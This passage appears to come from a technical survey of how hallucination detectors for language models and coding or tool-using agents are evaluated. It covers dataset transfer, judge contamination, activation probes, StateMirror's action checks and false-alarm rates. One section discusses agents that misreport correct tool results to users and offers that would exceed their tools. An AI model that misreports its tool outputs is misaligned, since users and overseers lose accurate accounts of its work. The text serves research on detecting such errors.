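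Prevalence in training isn't the whole explanation. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 model both learned from RAGTruth, yet on the Zhou summaries LettuceDetect has a recall of 0.75 and the Llama 2 model only 0.42. PsiloQA also differs from RAGTruth in that its models answered from memory. A direct test of prevalence would train the same detector on subsets of the same size and source, each with a different share of hallucinated responses. Huang and Lane didn't run this test. They advise developers to include enough examples of rare errors while keeping the mix close to what they expect in use, and warn that balancing the two classes is not enough.

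### Detectors trained on inserted errors

FAVA scores only 0.235 on FAVABench, even though both come from the same paper. FAVA was trained on inserted errors, while the errors in FAVABench are natural, so the benchmark is out-of-distribution for FAVA despite the shared name.

The score is weaker evidence against FAVA itself, because FAVABench is hard for every detector in the table, with a best score of 0.327, and its evidence differs from what the original annotators used. FAVA gains no advantage on its own benchmark, but it doesn't do much worse than the other detectors. It scores higher on RAGTruth's questions and summaries, but a program that never flags anything does better there, so those scores don't show successful transfer.

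Inserted errors can leave traces that a detector learns to spot instead of checking the text against the evidence. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured such traces with a baseline that compares only the wording of the correct and hallucinated answers. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In these tests the prompt contained both answers, so a probe reading the model's activations could pick up the same differences in wording. Across these four datasets, the baseline's score explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROC. On RAGTruth and one other dataset, where models had answered freely, the baseline performed at chance.

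Kovács and colleagues took several precautions against such traces in the KR Labs data. They did not pair the correct and altered versions of the same code answer. Their training prompt for code asks for an explanation of each span, and they used it for both clean and altered answers, because a difference in prompts would have revealed the label. A further check would be to train a classifier on the answers without the evidence. If the classifier could still tell altered answers from clean ones, the insertion had left traces.

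There is also evidence that detectors trained on inserted errors can find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average on the simplest of three tasks and mostly stayed within 0.05 on the other two, so the detectors had not just learned Qwen's style. However, the list of error types and the insertion procedure stayed the same, so the experiment couldn't show whether the detectors relied on traces that all three models left.

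The researchers then searched 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference and found 20 hallucinations. A Qwen3-32B detector trained only on inserted errors caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. That is a good result for transfer, but with only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to about 83%. The false-positive rate implies about 252 wrong flags among the other 1,141 reviews, so only about 7% of the flags were right.

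### Do LLM judges generalize better?

Huang and Lane conclude that prompted judges with reasoning are more robust across tasks than trained detectors. GPT-5-mini supports this on the six parts outside RAGTruth, where it averages 0.461 with reasoning and 0.422 without, against 0.366 for the Llama 2 model. The smaller judges barely beat the Llama 2 model even with reasoning, with Qwen3-4B averaging 0.369 and OLMo-3-7B 0.379. The advantage therefore seems to come from a strong model that reasons.

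Steady scores across tasks do not prove that a detector is robust, because the scores can all be low. GPT-5-mini's scores on the six tasks have a standard deviation of 0.07, the lowest in the main comparison. Qwen3-4B without reasoning also has a standard deviation of 0.07, but its average score is only 0.298.

On the KR Labs code answers, the trained detectors score much higher than the judges. The best trained detector, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, has a span F1 of 0.60, and the best judge, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 0.22. The comparison favors the trained detector because the same pipeline produced its training and test data. It was trained on thousands of edits by the same model that inserted the test errors, with the same types of error and the same limits on length. The judges had only a prompt to define what counts as an error and how much of it to mark.

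LettuceDetect-large was trained on RAGTruth's prose and scores 0.17 on the code answers, slightly below both judges. As in SHAM-Bench, a detector trained on similar data ranks first, a strong judge second and a detector trained on other data last.

The other KR Labs sources help separate the effects of familiar data from the difficulty of code. Kovács and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight judge, on all five new sources with the same general prompt. A prompt written for code raised its score on the code answers from 0.177 to 0.212.

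| Source | Trained Qwen 2B | Trained mmBERT | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| README files | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |

The trained detectors are familiar with the insertion pipeline for all five sources, but the Qwen detector's lead over the judge is 0.15 to 0.20 on the three kinds of document and about 0.4 on code and tool output. On research papers, the judge beats the trained mmBERT classifier. Familiarity with the pipeline therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap on code, where the judges also treated correct new lines as unsupported.

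The trained detectors were trained on data from every source in the KR Labs test set. Their 145,250 training examples include 15,090 from RAGTruth and 63,792 from PsiloQA, as well as the new data. The Qwen detector's overall span F1 of 0.689 is therefore an in-distribution score, as are its good results on RAGTruth and PsiloQA. FaithBench and HalluEntity would be better tests of whether it generalizes. Both judges in this study were open-weight models, so the results don't show how GPT-5-mini would do on code.

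### Whether judges have seen the test data

A language model used as a judge may also have an unfair advantage. The datasets in SHAM-Bench are public, so the model's training data may include the responses, or even the labels. This contamination would make an old benchmark in-distribution for the model, even though nobody trained it as a detector.

Rathmayr and colleagues warn that RAGTruth is older than all four models they used to read responses, so its text may have been in those models' training data. They didn't test for this, and Huang and Lane report no such test for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's results don't suggest that it memorized the labels, since it missed a quarter of the annotated spans and scored only 0.260 on FAVABench, but partial exposure could still have helped it.

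The correct answers in the KR Labs code data come from public GitHub patches, which may well have been in the judges' training data, but the inserted errors were new. A judge that had memorized the original patch should find the altered part more easily. The judges still did badly, so any memorization helped little.

An evaluator can check for contamination by changing the facts in an old example. In the bridge example, the evaluator could change the opening year to 1952 in the document and 1957 in the answer, and leave everything else the same. A judge that compares the answer with the document should do equally well on both versions. A lower score over many changed examples would suggest that the judge had relied on memory. The more reliable solution is to write new test examples from documents published after the judge's training ended.

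### Probes on new models and new datasets

Probes are also tied to the model they were trained on, because they read its activations. *CHORD* (2026) reports a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose activation vectors have the same length. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on each model and applied them to the other two. The probes did well on their own model but were close to chance on the others. Even when two models' vectors have the same length, the same position can mean different things in each.

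Rathmayr and colleagues train a probe on the activations of a fixed observer model as it reads the source, the question and the finished response. The probe needs no access to the model that wrote the response, so it can also check answers from closed models. With four different observers, its AUROC on RAGTruth's test set was between 0.879 and 0.894.

Since the training data contained responses from all six of RAGTruth's generating models, this result doesn't show how well the probe works on responses from a new one. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with one generating model left out at a time. With the amount of training data kept equal, the average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004. But the other five models had answered the same prompts, so the training data still included the source passages. When the researchers removed those prompts from training as well, AUROC changed by −0.003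 on average and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models. They conclude that leaving out a generating model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the drop could be larger for a model from 2026.

Changing the dataset had a larger effect. On HaluEval, the RAGTruth probes reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, but it does have summaries, and the same probes had scored 0.770 to 0.838 on those. Performance can therefore drop on a new dataset even when the task is the same. The scores on questions may be high partly because HaluEval's deliberately wrong answers are easy to recognize.

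Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether the response contained anything unsupported. The answers had an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information that the model's verdict leaves out. That may be true, but the probe had also learned RAGTruth's rules from 15,090 labelled examples, while the prompt contained none. A comparison on an unfamiliar dataset would distinguish between these explanations.

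Gupta and Buscaldi also use observers, but for each pair of models they train and test the classifier on text from the same generator, using an 80/20 split of one dataset, so their experiment doesn't test a new generator. Their evidence that a smaller observer can match Mistral 7B at finding where Mistral's hallucinations begin comes from one training run and 57 starting points. The best scores, 0.242 for the observer and 0.221 for Mistral, are too close to establish a difference on so few cases.

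Li and colleagues cover 17 datasets in OpenHalDet, but they train and test detectors within one dataset at a time, so their results don't measure transfer between datasets. Even within a dataset, results vary with the model under study. A probe that estimates semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 with Llama 3.2 3B, even though they refitted it for each model.

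Hussain and Kantarcioglu's findings seem to contradict the good results on RAGTruth. All 22 methods they tested on it, including trained probes, had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the dataset unsolved for methods that read activations. A lack of training data more likely explains their results. They used 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and their own probe had 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues had almost 38 times as many training responses and still needed to restrict their probe to stop it from memorizing them.

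*Readable but Not Controllable (2026)* reports how well hallucination detectors for the medical language model BioMistral-7B transfer between four medical datasets, with one detector trained on each dataset and tested on all four. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions, and the two PubMedQA sets contain questions about research abstracts.

| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, labelled |
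|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labelled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The four scores on familiar data average 0.80, and the other twelve average 0.60. Transfer is much better between the two PubMedQA sets than from either of them to the exam questions.

A drop should be calculated by comparing two detectors on the same test data, which means reading down a column of the table. On artificial PubMedQA, the detector trained on that dataset scores 0.95 and the MedQA detector scores 0.77, a drop of 0.18. Comparing the MedQA detector's scores on different datasets would hide this drop, because it scores only 0.66 on its own dataset and artificial PubMedQA is easier.

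### A hold-out procedure

The procedure below is for an evaluator who can retrain the detector.

1. Record where each example comes from: the source document, the dataset, the model that wrote the response, the type of error and whether the error is natural, induced or inserted.
2. Split the data by source document, and keep all responses to one document on the same side. For code, split by repository, as KR Labs did. Also look for documents that occur in more than one dataset, especially Wikipedia pages.
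3. Hold out one whole dataset, train on the others and test on the one held out. Repeat this for every dataset. If two datasets share generating models or sources, as PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM do, also hold them out together.
4. Hold out each generating model in turn. Remove its responses from the training data, along with every other response to the prompts used for testing. Include at least one recent model in the test.
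5. Hold out each type of error in turn. Remove whole responses that contain the type, because deleting only the labels would teach the detector that those errors are correct. Then measure recall on that type. Precision is not available for a single type, since a false alarm has no error type.
6. If the training data has inserted errors, test on natural ones. Test on errors from a different inserting model too, but don't treat this as a substitute.
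7. Make every choice before looking at the test scores. This includes the threshold, the prompt, the model checkpoint, the layer a probe reads and the weights for combining detectors. Use development data from the training datasets for these choices.
8. Report the drop for each held-out group:

drop = score when training includes data like the test group − score when training excludes it

Both versions of the detector should be trained on the same amount of data and tested on the same examples. If one has less training data, the drop in score also includes the effect of having fewer examples. A paired bootstrap over source documents gives a confidence interval for the drop. Results should include the drop for each dataset as well as the average, because good transfer to one similar dataset can hide a failure on another.

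Evaluators should report a score that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC or average precision, alongside F1 for each group. If only F1 drops, the detector may need a new threshold for that kind of data. If both drop, a new threshold won't be enough. For a probe, the evaluator must also load the observer at the numerical precision used in training. Rathmayr and colleagues once accidentally used a different precision, which lowered AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16.

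The same paper shows how much tuning on test data can affect scores. Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with LettuceDetect and chose the weights on the test set, which raised AUROC by only 0.0004 but F1 by 0.016 compared with equal weights. They had also scored about 944 configurations on that test set. To estimate how much picking the best combination of weight and observer inflated the scores, they repeatedly picked it on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half. The inflation was 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1. These amounts are small because the test set has 2,700 responses. Tuning on test data could inflate scores more on SHAM-Bench, which has 152 biographies.

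A buyer usually can't retrain a vendor's detector and may not know what data it was trained on. The best alternative is to build a new test set from the buyer's own recent documents and the outputs of the language model the buyer intends to use. The buyer can then run one strong LLM judge on both this set and a public benchmark for comparison. If the vendor's detector scores higher than the judge on the public benchmark but lower on the new data, as the Llama 2 model does outside RAGTruth, its published score is probably high largely because the benchmark resembles its training data.

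## Building a test set from agent actions

A test set for an agent has to contain actions as well as answers. The evidence for judging an action is the state of the environment just before it runs, including the files, the installed packages and the arguments each tool accepts. Unlike the fixed document used as evidence in a text benchmark, this state can change with every step. For example, the command `python reproduce.py` fails at step 4 if the agent hasn't written the script yet, and works at step 6 once it has. Each record therefore needs the action and a way to restore the environment as it was just before the action ran. Each label applies to one tool call, or one argument within it.

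### Actions with false preconditions

Shan and colleagues define hallucinated actions for StateMirror, their checker for coding agents. Let *s* be the state before action *a* runs, and let φ(a) be the set of conditions that *a* assumes. A probe ψ(p, s) looks up whether condition *p* is true in that state. The false conditions form the set

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false },

and the action is hallucinated if this set is not empty. For example, a script with the line `from dvc import DVC` assumes that a package called `dvc` exists and that it exports the name `DVC`. In one of the paper's cases the package exists but the name doesn't, so H holds one condition. The false condition locates the error in an action much as a span locates one in a text.

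Whether an action counts as a hallucination depends on which assumptions φ(a) includes. Running a script assumes that the script exists, while creating one assumes only that its folder exists. An agent may also import a package just to check whether it is installed. Read literally, the definition counts this as a hallucination if the package is missing, even though the agent wasn't assuming it was installed.

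### How often coding agents make such calls

To measure prevalence, Shan and colleagues started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes reported software bugs. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. A program then picked out as candidates the commands that ended in certain errors and the editor commands that the harness (the software around the agent) had rejected. Two of the researchers independently inspected each candidate's workspace and history, and a third settled disagreements.

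They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls, or 7.9% of all calls. At least one occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Much of that gap may come from run length, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

Wrong files or paths accounted for 43% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or names for 42%. Most of the rest broke a tool's rules, for example by passing arguments in the wrong order. 101 runs produced 1,220 of these malformed calls, about 12 each. Splitting the data by call would put near-copies of the same mistake in both the training and test sets, so all calls from a run should go in the same set.

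The 7.9% is a lower bound, because an action became a candidate only if it caused an error. The screening would have missed a script that catches its own import error, for example. The reported agreement between annotators, a Cohen's kappa of 0.869 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), covers only the type of hallucination, not whether a call was hallucinated at all.

### Where the negatives in the benchmark come from

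The researchers built the benchmark from failed runs of four coding agents. They searched the logs for error messages and collected 2,687 candidate actions. To rebuild the workspace for each action, they replayed the agent's earlier edits on the repository's original version. Annotators labelled the candidates independently and resolved differences by discussion.

The researchers then dropped 12 actions whose environment they couldn't recover and 167 whose stated conditions turned out to be true. That left 2,508 actions, the same number as in the benchmark, which has 1,401 positives and 1,107 negatives. The researchers don't say explicitly how they chose the negatives, but the matching totals imply that they must be failed actions the annotators judged not to be hallucinated, for example because a test ran properly and exposed a bug.

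The benchmark therefore contains no ordinary actions that worked. Failed actions are difficult negatives, because a judge that detects only that something went wrong will flag them too. But most of an agent's actions succeed, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often a detector would wrongly stop one of those. StateMirror's live trial is somewhat reassuring, since an execution failure followed 46 of its 50 warnings.

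Dropping the 167 actions could also have helped StateMirror. If annotators had called them hallucinated and the checker had found nothing wrong, they would have counted as misses. In the worst case, keeping all of them would have lowered StateMirror's recall from 0.722 to 0.645.

### Accuracy on the benchmark

The false-positive rates and the first row of this table follow from the paper's counts.

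| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.559 | 1.000 | 0.717 | 100% |
| Flags any action with a checkable condition | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 90% |
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 30% |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 17% |
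| Code linter | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 12% |

StateMirror's F1 is 0.213 higher than the best judge's, but only 0.10 higher than that of a program that flags every action. All three judges score below that program, but they are still more useful because each flags hallucinated actions more often than other failed actions. Kimi K3, for example, flags 45% of hallucinated actions and 17% of other failed ones.

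The judges also had less evidence than StateMirror. They received a description of the repository and a summary of earlier edits, while StateMirror could look up any file. The comparison would be fairer if the judges could list directories and search the code.

The baseline in the second row extracts conditions from an action exactly as StateMirror does, then flags the action without looking them up. The lookup cuts the false-positive rate from 90% to 6%. It also lowers recall, because StateMirror often extracts a condition from a hallucinated action but not the false one. Of StateMirror's 390 misses, 288 arose while it was parsing code or commands or reconstructing files.

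Results vary more between agents than the overall score suggests. The recall, the false-positive rate and the last column are again calculated from the paper's counts.

| Agent | Hallucinated actions | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 500 of 758 | 0.858 | 12.0% | 0.894 | 0.795 |
| Honeycomb | 570 of 853 | 0.633 | 2.1% | 0.771 | 0.801 |
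| Sonar | 205 of 490 | 0.649 | 3.2% | 0.767 | 0.590 |
| OpenHands | 126 of 407 | 0.698 | 6.4% | 0.759 | 0.473 |

StateMirror has no trained weights, but its developers chose which conditions to check after studying SWE-agent runs. It catches 86% of hallucinated actions on SWE-agent and 65% on the other three agents combined. Some of that gap may come from differences between the agents. For example, the hallucinated actions it misses on Honeycomb often involve command-line options it doesn't parse. Still, the results on the other three agents are a better guide to how it would perform on a new one.

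### Lower recall on successful runs

Shan and colleagues also tested StateMirror on 823 hallucinated calls from the successful runs in their prevalence study. Recall was 0.532, down from 0.722 on the benchmark. The drop is arguably larger, because those runs all came from SWE-agent, for which benchmark recall was 0.858.

The cause is a different mix of errors. Many of these calls failed because an object lacked an attribute at runtime or because of temporary files created during the run. Inspecting the workspace beforehand reveals neither problem. Excluding those cases, StateMirror caught 254 of 321 hallucinated commands and 164 of 178 calls that the harness had rejected.

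The precision of 0.989 on this set is weak evidence that the detector works well, because the set has only 43 negatives and flagging everything would already give a precision of 0.95. The published figures imply about 5 false alarms among the 43 negatives, a false-positive rate of roughly 12%.

### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

A precondition check passes any call that can run. When the agent in the bridge example gives a calculator the wrong opening year, the calculator exists and 1937 is a valid number, so all the preconditions hold. The check also passes an edit to the wrong file if that file exists. Shan and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition, and an evaluator who reports a recall of 0.722 should state that exclusion.

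Wrong argument values are a common error in tool calls. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the errors of 18 language models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. The four models with 70 billion parameters got 9% to 15% of their calls wrong. Between 39% and 56% of those errors were arguments of the right type with the wrong value. Invented tool or parameter names appeared in at most 0.4% of calls. BFCL isn't a coding environment, so the shares may differ for coding agents, but checking only names and types would still miss a large share of the errors.

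Another blind spot is that an agent can call the right tool, get the right result and then misreport it to the user. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with span labels for such answers. Most of the errors are inserted, often by changing the evidence instead of the answer. For example, if a tool returned 184 and the answer repeats it, replacing 184 with 95 in the tool's output makes the answer wrong.

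The team still found giveaways. One type of error was an offer to do something that no available tool could do, and 99% of those examples ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". They reworded these offers and added similar ones to correct answers, along with tools that could fulfil them. Detectors trained only on text without tool calls did poorly on the dataset, so a detector with a good RAGTruth score still needs to be tested on tool output.

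### Other units and other labels

Three other studies use different units. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, use a model's activations to predict whether its tool call is wrong. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, look for arguments that the user never supplied. AgentHallu, by Liu and colleagues, looks for the step that made a trajectory go wrong.

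| Study | Unit | Source of labels | Test data | Main result | Shared source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and colleagues | tool call | comparison with a reference call | calls from the Glaive dataset | F1 of 0.44 to 0.66 | yes, one dataset split in three |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | tool call and argument | simulated user, corrected by one person | 303 calls with new tools; 522 from ToolAlpaca | F1 of 0.870 and 0.670 with Qwen3-4B | yes for the first set, partly for the second |
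| AgentHallu | step | ten annotators with model drafts | 693 trajectories | 41.1% of steps found | no training, but tested models helped build it |

#### Tool calls judged from activations

Healy and colleagues took dialogues from Glaive, a public collection of function calls, hid the reference call and had a model write its own. A call counts as hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differ from the reference after normalization, even if it would have worked equally well. A small classifier then uses the activations of the model's last layer to detect hallucinated calls.

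The paper's main result is an accuracy of up to 86.4%. On the hallucinated calls, F1 is 0.66 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 for Qwen 7B. The table comparing methods lists 0.85, 0.72 and 0.77. These are averages over both classes, dominated by the correct calls, although the caption labels them as results for the hallucinated class. A simple alternative, generating the call three times and measuring agreement, has an F1 of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.62. For Qwen, the classifier's accuracy is 0.74, lower than the 0.83 from accepting every call.

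Even the corrected comparison is unreliable. For two of the models, the results cover all 2,411 calls, although a 20% test split would contain only about 482, so the results may include training data. For Llama, 43% of the calls in the classifier's results are hallucinated, but the sampling method's published precision, recall and accuracy imply about 24%, so the two methods were apparently tested on different sets of calls.

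Yeats and colleagues directly tested how much it matters that training and test data share a source. They trained linear probes to spot wrong argument values. Probes trained and tested on Glaive had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. When they were trained on BFCL and tested on Glaive, or the reverse, AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. BFCL offered only 750 calls per model, which may explain some of the loss when training on it but can't explain the weak transfer from Glaive, which has more than 35,000.

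Probes handled new types of error better than new data. Within BFCL, probes trained on some error types and tested on others still had an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. But even when probes were trained and tested on data from the same source, catching 90% of the errors on BFCL meant flagging about 34% of correct calls from the largest models and 50% to 60% from models with about 8 billion parameters.

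#### Arguments the user never gave

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector, the Latent Critic, covers some of the valid calls that StateMirror lets through. It checks calls against the conversation. For example, a simulated user needs a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on a certain date. It reveals these details gradually and keeps a hidden checklist of what it has revealed. If the user has only mentioned Sydney and the agent books a flight with a date, the date is ungrounded, even if the agent guessed correctly.

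These automatic labels agreed with human judgment in 89% of cases, and one annotator corrected the test sets. Searching the conversation for each value would have missed 51% of the hallucinated values, because they appeared somewhere in it, for instance as the value of something else.

The Latent Critic is a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own model. Right after a call, it writes a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". With Qwen3-4B, it had an AUROC of 0.966 on tasks with unseen tools and 0.925 on scenarios from ToolAlpaca, a separate collection. F1 fell more, from 0.870 to 0.670, partly because ungrounded calls made up 35% of the first test set and 21% of the second. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught about 39% of ungrounded calls in both sets.

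With a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the AUROC dropped from 0.926 to 0.649 on ToolAlpaca, so the method does not always transfer as well as it did with Qwen. Both test sets also use the same kind of simulated user and the same labelling rules as the training data, so neither shows how well the detector would work with real people, who may imply a date without stating it.

#### The step where a run went wrong

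AgentHallu labels the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Its 693 trajectories come from seven agent frameworks, and 443 of them count as hallucinated because the final answer is wrong. This broad definition includes arithmetic errors.

Accuracy drops to an average of 11.6% on tool-use errors across five proprietary models, though the abstract's wording suggests that this figure is for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini found 14.6% of the steps with these errors and Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 19.4%, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. Prompting GPT-5 to read the trajectory one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

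No detector in the study was trained on AgentHallu, but the benchmark isn't independent of the models it tests. Four of the 13 tested models also served as judges, and the builders removed the cases on which all four agreed, so each of them lost its easiest successes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, could have an advantage because they drafted the solutions that guided the annotators.

People also find it hard to label steps. AgentHallu's annotators initially agreed on 77.9% of steps, in trajectories that average 7.6 steps. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Two annotators picked the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. Experts settled the disagreements. The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the team's own method did so in 24.1%.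 Because the labels are this uncertain, a score that accepts nearby steps should be reported alongside the exact-match score.

Inserting the errors avoids this uncertainty. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, altered plans, tool calls and readings of tool output in real trajectories, so they know where each error begins. The best of 14 models scored 72.4% at judging the English trajectories and 64.6% at judging the Chinese ones. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50%. However, later steps may not fit the inserted error unless the builders regenerate them, and a detector can exploit the mismatch.

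### Choosing actions for a new test set

A new test set should include actions that worked. Few of these are hallucinated, so labelling them all is unnecessary, and a weighted random sample is enough. Suppose a log holds 1,000 failed and 9,000 successful actions. Annotators label all the failures and 300 of the successes, so each labelled success stands for 30. If the detector wrongly flags 20 failures and 3 of the sampled successes, the estimate for the whole log is 20 + 3 × 30 = 110 false alarms. A benchmark made only of failures would have shown 20. The estimate is rough because so few sampled successes were flagged, and a larger sample would make it more precise.

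The test set should also include the same command in more than one state of the environment. For a coding agent, the evaluator can include `python reproduce.py` once before the script exists and once after. A detector that looks only at the command's text will give both the same label and get one wrong. Ivanov and colleagues used a similar method for text after finding that answer length revealed some of the errors. They added copies with the same answer but different evidence, so that the correct label changed.

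Tool names need to vary too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the user's request the same but replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under another name. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B then chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for about 50% of requests, up from about 20%. Four stronger models did so for 20–31% of requests, up from 4–9%. A test set with only familiar names would contain few of these errors.

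The team also tried five methods for preventing wrong tool choices. The researchers had tuned all five on the original tool names. Each method helped with those names but made results worse after the names were replaced. A detector tuned on one set of tools could fail in the same way, so its recall and false-positive rate should be reported separately for original and renamed tools.

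## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms over a long run

Precision depends on prevalence, which is usually much lower in use than in a test set, so a benchmark's precision and F1 say little about how often an alarm will be right. Suppose a detector reads N actions and a share π of them are hallucinated. With recall r, it catches rπN of those. With false-positive rate f, it wrongly flags f(1 − π)N of the others. Its precision is therefore

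precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

On StateMirror's benchmark, r is 0.722, f is 5.8% and π is 56%, which gives a precision of 0.94. In the prevalence study by Shan and colleagues, 7.9% of calls were hallucinated. At that prevalence, the same r and f give a precision of 0.52, so almost half the alarms would be false. The table shows the same calculation for the other detectors, with counts per 1,000 actions, 79 of which are hallucinated.

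| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision, benchmark | Precision at 7.9% | F1, benchmark | F1 at 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 57 | 53 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 35 | 154 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 42 | 274 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 43 | 355 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Flags any action with a checkable condition | 78 | 827 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

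The ranking also changes at the lower prevalence. Qwen3.7 Plus has the best F1 of the three judges on the benchmark, but Kimi K3 overtakes it at 7.9% because it raises fewer false alarms. The program in the last row ranks above all three judges on the benchmark and below all three at 7.9%. Similarly, in *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, one detector ranks second by F1 although it flags 59% of real images as AI-generated.

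### Why live precision was higher

Shan and colleagues also ran StateMirror alongside SWE-agent on 385 tasks, in a mode that logs warnings without blocking actions. It checked 3,829 actions and raised 50 warnings. Execution failures confirmed 46 of them, for a precision of 0.92 (95% confidence interval about 0.81 to 0.98).

The calculation above would have predicted about 220 correct warnings and 204 false ones. Both actual counts were lower, but false alarms were much further below the prediction. There were four in almost 3,800 actions, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, compared with 5.8% on the benchmark.

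The most likely reason is that the benchmark's negatives are all hard cases, actions that failed for reasons other than hallucination, while most of an agent's actions are ordinary ones that a lookup rarely gets wrong. If StateMirror wrongly flagged 5.8% of the hard cases and no ordinary actions, an overall false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that hard cases make up about 2% of the non-hallucinated actions. The formula is still correct, but it assumes that r and f stay the same when prevalence changes, which holds only if the negatives in use resemble those in the test.

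The drop in correct warnings has a different explanation, possibly that the live agent made fewer such mistakes. It ran on a Qwen3.8 model, newer than those in the prevalence study, which used runs published in 2024. Confirmed warnings covered 1.2% of the live actions, which implies a prevalence of about 1.7% if recall matched the benchmark's. Recall may also have been lower, but live recall is unknown because nobody labelled the actions that StateMirror let through.

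StateMirror may also have checked only part of each live run, in which case the 0.1% applies only to that part. The 3,829 actions come to about ten per task, whereas runs with warnings in the paper's second live trial averaged 56 steps.

Shan and colleagues didn't run the LLM judges live. The judges' precision of 0.11 to 0.19 may be an underestimate for the same reason, but a judge that can't look up files might also flag many ordinary actions. We would need a labelled sample of ordinary actions to settle this.

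### How false alarms accumulate

An agent takes many actions per task, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n non-hallucinated actions is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 56 actions is 43% if false alarms are independent. The table also includes runs of 100 actions, the step limit in the second live trial.

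| False-positive rate per action | Expected false alarms in 56 actions | Chance of at least one in 56 | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.56 | 43% | 63% |
| 5.8% | 3.2 | 96% | over 99% |

Solving the formula for f gives the highest false alarm rate a developer can accept. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in 56 actions at 5%, f must be about 0.09%, or less than one in 1,000.

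But errors are rarely independent. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, starts from the observation that scores at different steps of a run generally depend on one another. Most of StateMirror's false alarms on the benchmark came from files created during the run, text that looked like a path, or temporary conditions missing from the reconstructed workspace. A checker that misjudges a newly created file once may misjudge it every time the agent uses it.

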